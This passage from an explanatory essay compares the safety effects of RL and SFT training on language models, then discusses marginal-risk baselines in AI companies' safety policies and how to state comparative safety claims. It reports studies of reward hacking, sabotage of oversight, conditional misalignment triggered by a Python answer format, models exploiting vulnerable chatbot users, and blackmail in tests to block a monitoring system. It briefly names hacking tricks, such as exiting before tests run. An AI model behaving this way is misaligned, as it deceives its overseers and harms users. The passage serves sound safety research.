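This could reverse a ranking. If SFT made 30% of answers misaligned from either start, while RL made 20% misaligned from the safety-trained start and 40% from the helpful-only start, RL would be safer than SFT only for the safety-trained model. Wang and colleagues' results are compatible with such a reversal but don't demonstrate one. They used GPT-4o for SFT and o3-mini for RL, so a difference between the two rows of the table could come from the models rather than the methods. They also had to choose when to stop each RL run, because later versions of the models gave more incoherent answers as well as more misaligned ones, and they used the last version with less than 5% incoherent answers.

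The result also depends on the kind of harm tested. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment, so testing only for malicious answers would have missed these increases.

### SFT on a model's own answers

In one experiment in *RL's Razor*, forgetting depended on the source of the answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*, using only SFT.

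Their experiment used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that gives bad behaviour an innocent explanation. A model that learns to lie when told to should be less likely to lie in general. The researchers told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer trivia questions with obviously wrong answers and to handle everything else truthfully. They kept 6,000 questions to which both models had given confident, wrong answers. They also discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", because without a filter of this kind, a model trained on its own answers would have had almost nothing to learn.

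They then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers and another on Qwen's, with the instruction included in every example. They tested the copies with eight open-ended questions, each asked 100 times. When the test included the same instruction, the copy trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time, and the copy trained on Qwen's did so about 21.8% of the time. When they changed the instruction to ask for "obvious" or "right" answers, the copy trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

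The only intended difference between the two copies was the source of the answers, so this is good evidence that a model's own answers can be safer to train on. It isn't evidence that RL is safer than SFT, because neither copy was trained with a reward. If anything, it suggests that a developer could get part of the benefit with SFT.

The result also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 and with Qwen, using a longer instruction in some runs and a stricter filter in others.

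| Model and set-up | Misaligned after training on its own answers | Misaligned after training on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer instruction | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer instruction | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, original instruction and filter | about 12% | about 12% |
| Qwen3-32B, original instruction, stricter filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |

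Qwen's own answers were much safer than GPT-4.1's only with the stricter filter. That filter rejected most of GPT-4.1's answers, and the ones it kept were further from what Qwen would have written. So answers from another model vary, and some are almost as good as the model's own.

To measure this, Dubiński and colleagues collected wrong answers to about 5,000 questions from five models. For each question, they ranked the five answers by their probability under the model to be trained, then made one training set for each rank. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 0.2% of the time after training on the first set, which had the most probable answers, 8.7% after the fourth and 7.4% after the fifth. Qwen was misaligned 2.7% of the time after the first set and 15.8% after the fourth.

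But a model's own lies were no safer to train on than lies from other sources when the training examples left out the instruction that explained why the model was lying. Without that instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned between 17.9% and 24.9% of the time, with slightly higher rates for the more probable answers.

Including reasoning also reduced misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's wrong answers together with the reasoning Qwen had written before each one, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned, compared with 6.3% when the reasoning was removed. RL on reasoning models usually combines a model's own answers with written reasoning, so both may offer some protection, but the researchers left tests of RL to future work.

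### Where the tester looks

Most of *Conditional misalignment* concerns models that look safe until a prompt resembles their training data. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in the training data, 25% of the answers were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%.

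If a developer compares SFT on this mixture with SFT on the helpful conversations alone, the two models look about equally safe on ordinary questions, but with the Python format the one trained on the mixture is far less safe.

The format of the test questions also affects how well a method appears to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that SFT on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 benign examples and reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero on ordinary questions. With the Python format, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which is low but about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

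RL can leave the same kind of problem. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, Monte MacDiarmid and his co-authors took models that had learned to reward hack and trained them further with RLHF on chat prompts. Misalignment vanished in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. They also found that inoculation prompting during RL reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. When they instead added a permissive instruction to recorded attempts and ran SFT on them, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests. This is one of the closer comparisons between RL and SFT, and RL did better, but it only covers training with inoculation prompting, which many training runs don't use.

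### When a larger model is safer

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used the same RL algorithm, GRPO, to train 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments.

In Therapy Talk, the model is a therapy chatbot and its users have existing problems, such as drinking to cope with stress. In Action Advice, it is a general chatbot whose users are thinking about doing something risky for the first time, such as taking up smoking. In Political QA, users ask about politics. Half the users in each environment want the model to agree with them, and the other half want sound advice or a balanced answer. A second model predicts how satisfied each user would be, on a scale from 1 to 10, and that prediction is the reward. The model being trained can therefore get a higher reward by telling users who want agreement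 what they want to hear, but it can also do so harmlessly, such as by improving its tone.

A third model scored how harmful each response was, also from 1 to 10. Eshuijs and colleagues subtracted the average score for users who wanted sound advice from the average for users who wanted agreement. A model that averaged 7 with users who wanted agreement and 2 with those who wanted sound advice would have a gap of 5, which would mean it had learned to pick out the users it could exploit. They compared the largest gap during training with the size of the model.

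| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouraging a problem the user already has | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Encouraging the user to start something risky | +0.81 |
| Political QA | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

These are rank correlations. A value of +1 would mean that the models had the same order by harm as by size, and −1 that the order was reversed. Larger models learned less harmful behaviour in Therapy Talk and more in the other two. The result for Political QA is fragile, because leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation to 0.12.

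The reversal between Therapy Talk and Action Advice is the more striking, since both involve a chatbot talking to someone about a bad idea. Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find the cause. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. Adding descriptions of vulnerable users had a small and unreliable effect. When they also removed the differences in how the two groups of users wrote, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk. The researchers think larger models respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but are better at detecting from someone's tone that flattery will work.

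A developer couldn't have predicted most of this from standard safety tests. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinions. Models that did better on it learned much less harmful behaviour in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87), but it predicted results in Therapy Talk poorly. The models' behaviour before RL was also a weak predictor. In Therapy Talk, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed at zero for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended up worse than the two smallest Qwen models.

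All of this compares starting models and environments under one method. Larger models are also more capable, so it doesn't hold capability equal.

### The claim about off-policy training

Eshuijs and colleagues also conclude that on-policy RL gives a model a safety buffer that off-policy RL and SFT lack. They tested only the part about on-policy RL, since every training run in the paper uses GRPO. The appendix on additional experiments reports checks of the graders, the starting models and the statistics, but no off-policy or SFT runs.

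The evidence for the buffer comes from training the base and chat versions of two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, in Therapy Talk. The base versions learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while their own chat versions learned to do so little or not at all. Since the base and chat versions are the same size, the protection must come from the post-training that produced the chat versions. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute it to safety training, though post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

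They infer from this that if safety training protects a model by making its harmful answers rare, it should give less protection off-policy, where the harmful answers come from somewhere else. The argument is reasonable, and Wang and colleagues' results fit it, since earlier safety training made little difference when they ran SFT on GPT-4o. But neither team trained the same safety-trained model with both methods on the same task.

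The buffer also seems to depend on the environment. Eshuijs and colleagues compared base and chat versions only in Therapy Talk. In Action Advice, the larger chat models had also had safety training, but they still learned more harmful behaviour from RL than the smaller ones did.

### Final scores and increases

Even when two runs use the same RL on the same tasks, we can decide which was worse in two ways. A developer choosing a model to release wants to know which one is more misaligned after RL. Someone measuring the damage from RL has to subtract each model's score before RL from its score afterwards.

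This distinction matters in *Shallow Beliefs*, where Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a developer could protect a model in advance from the effects of learning to reward hack. They generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on them. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged.

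They then ran GRPO on this model and on the original Llama model, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into the program, and the system prompt hinted at both tricks. Runs with and without the documents reached a hack rate of nearly 100%.

The misalignment score was an average of ten measures. Eight came from an automated auditor that talked with the model and looked for different kinds of misbehaviour. The other two were how often the model misbehaved when it could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and how often it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules.

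The documents made the model worse on final scores. After RL, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest in the group of four, so chance alone would produce this split about 0.8% of the time.

The comparison of increases is less clear, because the documents had already made the model more misaligned before any RL. Suppose the average scores had been as follows. (These numbers are invented.)

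| Starting model | Before RL | After RL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| With the documents | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The second model would end up more misaligned, although RL had done both models the same amount of damage.

In the real experiment, RL raised misalignment substantially from both starting points. The model with the documents started higher, so the two increases must have differed by less than the final scores did. Its higher start came mainly from the blackmail scenario. When Jose and Stastny repeated the analysis without that scenario, the starting difference was much smaller, but the runs with the documents still ended up significantly worse. This suggests that the documents also made RL more damaging, as Jose and Stastny believe, though by less than the final scores alone would imply.

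Two other changes made the same RL much safer. When Jose and Stastny fixed the weaknesses in the environment, the model couldn't learn to hack and didn't show the same rise in misalignment. When they left the weaknesses in but told the original model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it learned to hack but ended up about as aligned as models that never learned to.

### RL as safety training

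In the experiments so far, researchers rewarded or demonstrated bad behaviour, or left the model an easy way to cheat. Developers also use both methods to make models safer. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares them for that purpose on reasoning models and reports that RL worked better.

The harm in this comparison was helping with harmful requests. On a test called AttaQ, which scores safety from 0 to 1, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 0.35 for questions involving deception. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model with the same architecture and size, got 0.91. The distilled model's low score can't simply be blamed on RL. DeepSeek had used RL to train R1, but the smaller model learned its reasoning by imitating R1's outputs, which is SFT.

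Reasoning also made a difference within a single model. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, scored 0.71 on the deception questions with reasoning and 0.90 without. Both scores come from the same trained parameters, so the difference depends on how someone uses the model.

Jia and colleagues then tried to improve safety with SFT on STAR-1, a set of safe reasoning and answers that other researchers had produced with DeepSeek-R1. The distilled DeepSeek model's average AttaQ score rose by 0.39, while the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, rose by only 0.02. Granite had been the safer of the two, but the DeepSeek model scored higher after SFT.

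Jia and colleagues think the STAR-1 data suited the DeepSeek model because the data came from a closely related model. They measured the probability each model assigned to the STAR-1 text, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. This resembles Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, where training worked better on answers close to the model's own, although here the training was meant to teach good behaviour. Granite also had less room to improve, which may explain some of the difference.

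The choice of data also mattered. SFT on another safety dataset, SafeChain, lowered the DeepSeek model's score for explicit content from 0.52 to 0.49. STAR-1, though, noticeably reduced the model's performance on difficult science questions.

Jia and colleagues ran RL on prompts from STAR-1, using a policy gradient algorithm with a KL penalty, and rewarded the model for safety in both its reasoning and its final answer. In an initial test on the distilled DeepSeek model, SFT made the model much safer and left its score on a mathematics competition about the same, while RL improved both safety and the mathematics score. They report that RL gave larger and more consistent safety gains than SFT across three families of models.

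This is a direct comparison of RL with SFT on the same dataset, but the two methods trained the models on different answers. In SFT, the models had to copy answers that suited some of them better than others, while RL could reward any safe answer a model produced. Comparing RL with SFT on each model's own safe answers would be a fairer test of whether the reward itself helps. One of the two safety tests measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, which doesn't show whether it has also started refusing harmless ones.

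RL's advantage depends on the reward being good. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which RL with deliberately harmful rewards damaged a model's safety more than harmful SFT did.

### Which method looked safer

Only three rows of the table below compare RL directly with SFT, and SFT looks safer in one of them. The row for forgetting comes from *RL's Razor*.

| Harm | Looked safer | Compared with | Evidence |
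|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting old abilities | RL | SFT with common settings | Shenfeld and colleagues; less clear after careful tuning of SFT |
| Helping with harmful requests | RL as safety training | SFT as safety training | Jia and colleagues; reasoning models |
| Loss of safety after deliberately harmful training | SFT | RL | Studies cited by Huang and colleagues |
| Broad misalignment after RL on bad advice | Safety-trained start | Helpful-only start | Wang and colleagues; no such difference under SFT |
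| Misalignment when the test repeats the training instruction | SFT on the model's own answers | SFT on another model's answers | Dubiński and colleagues; clear for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, mixed for Qwen3-32B |
| Encouraging a user's existing problem | RL on a larger model | RL on a smaller model | Eshuijs and colleagues; Therapy Talk |
| Encouraging a risky first step, or echoing a user's politics | RL on a smaller model | RL on a larger model | Eshuijs and colleagues; fragile for politics |
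| Misalignment after reward hacking, by final score | RL on the original model | RL after documents that approve of hacking | Jose and Stastny; smaller difference by increase |

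## Which baseline can justify a decision

A developer who knows which of two training methods is safer may still have no good reason to use it, because both may be riskier than anyone should accept.

AI companies have a similar problem when they decide whether to release a model, and people have argued about baselines far more there than for training methods. The argument is about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Marginal risk can be low because the model is safe or because the baseline is dangerous.

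### Four baselines

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, list four baselines for a new model: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Each could also serve as a baseline for a training method. In the table, an agent trained with RL has a 3% chance of causing some harm. (All the figures are invented.)

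| Baseline | What the RL agent is compared with | Risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | A person doing the same job | 2% | +1 percentage point |
| An earlier date | The tools people had in 2023 | 0.5% | +2.5 points |
| The company's previous model | An agent from its last RL run | 2.9% | +0.1 points |
| A competitor's model | An agent from a company that checks its rewards less carefully | 4% | −1 point |

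A company that wanted to release this agent could truthfully report that it was barely riskier than the last one, or safer than a competitor's. Someone who wanted to stop the release could just as truthfully report that it was six times as risky as what people had in 2023.

A human baseline is hard to measure well, though it may seem the most natural choice. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent for comparisons between people and models to be meaningful. An agent may also do far more work than a person. If it makes half as many mistakes per job but does a hundred times as many jobs, it makes fifty times as many mistakes in total.

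Some companies use a fixed date as the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare specialists the team would need if the best AI models available were those of 2023. Microsoft's framework instead compares a model with the tools available now, including open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, so its baseline rises whenever someone publishes a more dangerous open-weights model.

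### Comparing with a competitor

Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with the competitor baseline. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. A company could then weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

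Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for this. Anthropic argued that the extra risk from its own models would be small in such a case. OpenAI argued that a competitor's unsafe release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. This is reasonable up to a point, because if a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second company may prevent nothing by refusing. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about paying for safeguards when their competitors don't, although this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

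OpenAI put four conditions on using its clause. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025.

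These conditions are hard to check. A company can struggle to judge even its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model needed them. A competitor's safeguards are harder to judge, because companies keep some secret and others can't be seen in the model's behavior.

A competitor's training method is usually harder still to judge. Outsiders can prompt a released model but can't inspect the RL environments used to train it. Williams and colleagues point out that companies can get equivalent results from different implementations of techniques such as RLHF and filtering. A company that learns a competitor skips some step could therefore wrongly conclude that the competitor's models are less safe.

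Even a company with perfect information could raise the total risk by copying a competitor. Williams and colleagues give three conditions under which copying would not change the total risk from deliberate misuse, assuming the two models are equally capable. Bad actors must know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that bad actors always know or can always switch, and they think using both would probably bring some benefit because models can have complementary strengths.

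Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a model. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each, and a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to ten users in a million with weak safeguards and to one in a million with strong ones. If only one company has weak safeguards, 110 people get dangerous advice, and the number rises to 200 if the other company weakens its safeguards to match. Williams and colleagues think the total risk is even less likely to stay the same for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second such model could double the risk, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

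Harm during training or testing adds up in the same way. OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face did not reduce the harm to the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had broken into. A developer therefore can't justify a hazardous RL run by pointing out that a competitor's is just as bad.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators do use comparisons, but they expect a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

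### How the policies have changed

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the version of 8 July keeps the new approach. The old policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, although a footnote allowed exceptions. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those developers would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

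Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this changes the baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards for future models and would lower them only if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from a lower level and will go further if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to commit to protecting more capable models against theft by a hostile state, but now recommends it to the whole industry instead. Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

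The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish more about absolute risk. For each type of threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

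Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but later became more positive. They argue that the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to call an increase in risk small when it wasn't. They also think that if Anthropic publishes a report that the risk is unacceptable and goes ahead anyway, people will react less strongly than they would have reacted to a pause. This is a serious weakness, because the policy lets Anthropic report a high absolute risk and still base its decision on the marginal one, except when it has a clear lead or all its main competitors have strong safety measures.

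OpenAI has changed less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance and called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would change to cover safeguards in both training and deployment, but did not mention the competitor clause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 version.

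OpenAI's leaders have since argued for common standards. InfoCom reported in December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think these would let companies develop more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that pausing training had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Its proposed measure may not make comparison much easier, because perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, as its chief scientist conceded, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

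### How small increases add up

A company that compares each model only with its predecessor can release a long series of models without finding a large increase in risk. The same can happen when every company compares its models with those already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates two baselines that developers often fail to distinguish. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

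Suppose the risk of some catastrophe was 1% in 2023, and each new model raises it to 10% above its previous level.

| Models released since 2023 | Risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.73% | 10% | 573% |

If a rule allows each new model to raise the risk by up to 10% over the previous one, ten models can all pass and still raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. A company can also get around the rule by splitting a large increase across several releases. A model that raises the risk by 21% would fail, but two models that raise it by 10% each would pass and bring the risk to the same level. A limit on the increase per year would make this harder.

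A yearly limit for each company would still allow total risk to grow quickly. If ten companies each raise the total by 1% every month, it grows by more than 10% a month, and each company can say its own contribution is small. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly weaken theirs to avoid falling behind.

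When the baseline is "current practice", it changes with each new model, so comparisons against it can miss a gradual change in safety. Suppose a developer trains each new model with slightly more RL on hard problems, compares it with the previous model and finds almost no difference in safety. The tenth model may have had many times as much RL as the first, but nobody has compared those two models. Replacing the reference model for a KL penalty with newer copies of the model being trained can also hide a gradual change, because the penalty then measures only the change since the last replacement.

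*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A pre-AI baseline would show the increase in the last column of the table, but not how much a particular decision would change the risk. If an equally dangerous model is already public, withholding a second one won't return the risk to its 2023 level.

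### The case of three developers

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a justification for dangerous AI development. They object that "everyone else is doing it" doesn't normally excuse putting people's lives at risk, and that the concept discourages companies from agreeing to stop together. They also argue that with only a few leading developers, each one's share of the risk can't be very small.

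That last argument seems to be wrong, but the reason it fails makes marginal risk look worse. In a simple example from this debate, each of three companies has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first company to succeed determines what happens, and there is a 10% chance that its system is aligned well enough to prevent disaster. The chance that at least one company succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 90% of that, or about 89%.

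| Number of companies | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If the other two companies carry on regardless, any one of the three can correctly say it adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk. The three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28%. More than 80 points don't appear in any company's marginal risk because they would remain if that company alone stopped.

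Meta's 2025 framework has this problem if we read it literally. A model reaches the framework's critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release models that could each make the catastrophe happen, removing either model would not prevent it, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this definition in practice.

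Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

The three-company example depends on very high risks. If each company instead had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 2.97% and each company's marginal risk would be 0.98 percentage points. The marginal risks would add up to 2.94 points, almost the whole total. The example also assumes that one company's actions don't affect the others. But if one company stopped, that might persuade others to stop or leave them with more customers, and each new competitor might make the rest hurry.

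If the companies all train their agents with the same kind of RL, their systems are also likely to fail for the same reasons. When another company adopts that method, its marginal risk is small because everyone else already uses it, even if the method is very dangerous.

The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. If one company is deciding alone and the others won't react, its choice changes the risk in the example by 2.88 points. If all three are negotiating an agreement, or a government is deciding whether to allow such systems at all, the decision could change the risk by 89.28 points. A government that relied on each company's estimate of its marginal risk would greatly underestimate how much risk it could prevent.

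### What marginal risk is good for

The best argument for marginal risk is that people can often measure it even when a harm is too rare to measure the absolute risk. Williams and colleagues accept this argument and consider marginal risk a generally sensible approach, though they object to the competitor baseline.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, similarly propose that organisations wanting to replace an existing process with an AI system compare the two directly. Evaluators would usually check the decisions of both against the right answers, but these may be unknown, expensive to obtain or available only years later. A direct comparison can show whether the replacement adds risk, but not that the old process was acceptable. Chen, Ma and colleagues note that people sometimes consider a long-standing system safe only by convention.

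Limits on absolute risk can require comparisons too. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) want developers and governments to set thresholds for risks nobody should accept. They warn that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range, so they recommend a margin of safety. They also recommend identifying "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with suitable base cases. The same experiment could be used to judge both the increase in risk and how close the total is to the threshold, provided that the baseline stays fixed and its risk has been estimated.

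A promise about absolute risk also holds whatever competitors do. Suppose a developer has promised to keep its own system's risk below 1%, and the system would carry a 2% risk after SFT or 1.2% after RL. The developer can't use either method yet, even if competitors' systems already carry a 10% risk.

Anthropic would reply that keeping such a promise could make the world less safe. Suppose its competitors would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if Anthropic stopped, but only 8% if it continued, because it would share its safety research and set an example. If Anthropic's own system added 1.2 points, the total risk if it continued would be about 9.2%, so on these invented figures stopping would be more dangerous.

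This argument also uses marginal risk, with Anthropic's own withdrawal as the baseline. Its conclusion is that risk would decrease, so it doesn't depend on a small increase being harmless. But the evidence for it is much harder to get than a comparison between two models, because nobody can run the experiment in which Anthropic stops. Anthropic, which makes the estimate, also has a commercial interest in the answer. A developer could defend its use of RL in the same way, by arguing that if it gave up RL, its customers would go to companies that use RL less carefully. It would have to show how many would leave, which companies they would choose and how much riskier those companies' systems were.

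## How to state a comparative safety claim

If a developer compares two training methods and reports only that "RL was less safe", managers, regulators and other researchers can't check the result or tell whether it applies to them. A complete claim has eight parts.

| Part of the claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The method as actually run | Readers blame RL in general for a fault in one grader |
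| The comparator | Readers supply their own and disagree about which method is safer |
| The starting model | A developer who starts from a different model wrongly expects the same result |
| What is held equal | A model looks safer only because it learned less |
| The harm and its measure | A test for malicious answers misses a model that cheats |
| The setting | Readers apply a result from a chat test to an agent with tools |
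| The size of the difference, with its uncertainty | A tiny or accidental difference looks important |
| The decision it serves | Someone uses "safer than the other one" as a reason to release a model that is still too dangerous |

A developer who includes the setting in a claim can still mislead people by averaging across settings. Suppose 90% of a model's work is conversation and 10% is coding. (These figures, and any below without a named source, are invented.) The RL version does something harmful in 0.1% of conversations and 4% of coding tasks, while the SFT version does so in 0.6% of conversations and 1% of coding tasks. The RL version is safer on average, with a harm rate of 0.49% against 0.64%, but it does harm four times as often in coding.

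*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from records of their use, separates these two quantities: how well a model would do on average if the whole target population used it, and how well it would do in a particular context. The paper recommends the average for comparing a fixed set of models and the context-specific figure for recommending a model to a user. A company that sells a coding agent should report the 4%.

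An average also depends on which prompts the tester thought of. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from their models with a Python format that few testers would think to try. The format worked even when only 5% of the training mixture was insecure code.

### What clinical trials specify

Doctors learn to divide a question about a treatment into four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. "Does aspirin work?" might become "In adults who have had a heart attack, does daily aspirin reduce deaths within five years, compared with a placebo?" In a comparison of training methods, the starting model takes the place of the population.

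Drug regulators want more detail. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug development, adopted E9(R1), an addendum on clinical trials that covers the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate. According to ICH's training material, an estimand summarises what the outcomes would be in the same patients under the different treatments. No patient can take both treatments from the same starting point, so trials rely on random assignment. AI developers have an advantage because they can copy a model exactly and train each copy differently.

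*ICH E9 Addendum adopted* lists four attributes of an estimand: the treatment, the population, the variable to measure and a summary for comparing the treatments, such as a difference between averages. Researchers have to define these before the trial. They also have to decide how to handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean. The FDA, the American drug regulator, gives the examples of patients stopping the assigned treatment, using another one or dying.

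Training runs have intercurrent events, as clinical trials do. Anthropic discarded three days of an RL run when the model began gaming its reward, and Wang and colleagues chose an earlier version of a model when later ones became incoherent. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists five strategies for handling such events, and the choice of strategy can change which method looks safer.

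Suppose a developer makes ten RL runs. Seven go as planned and produce models that give harmful answers 2% of the time. In the other three, the developer notices reward hacking when the harmful-answer rate has reached 6%, repairs the grader, and brings the rate down to 1%. Without the repair, those runs would have ended at 12%. Ten SFT runs all end at 3% and need no repairs.

| Strategy | What the developer reports | RL | SFT | Looks safer |
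|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Final rate, whether or not there was a repair | 1.7% | 3% | RL |
| Hypothetical | Final rate if nobody had made repairs | 5% | 3% | SFT |
| Composite | Share of runs that needed a repair or ended above 5% | 30% | 0% | SFT |
| While on treatment | Rate at the end of the run or just before the repair | 3.2% | 3% | SFT, slightly |
| Principal stratum | Final rate in runs that would need no repair under either method | 2% | 3% | RL |

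Customers who will use the finished models need the figure that includes repairs. A researcher who wants to know what the original reward does to a model needs the figure without repairs, which is harder to get because someone has to let a faulty run continue or estimate how it would have ended. A developer who chooses the strategy after seeing the results can make either method look safer.

Medical statisticians still find parts of this difficult. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (EIWG, 2025), from a working group on estimands, asks for more guidance on which intercurrent events researchers should identify.

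### Claims that a method is "not much worse"

Sometimes a new treatment only has to be about as good as the old one, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to take. Researchers can then run a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept, and the new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference is on the acceptable side of the margin. For a comparison of risks, the condition is

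upper limit of (risk of new method − risk of old method) < margin

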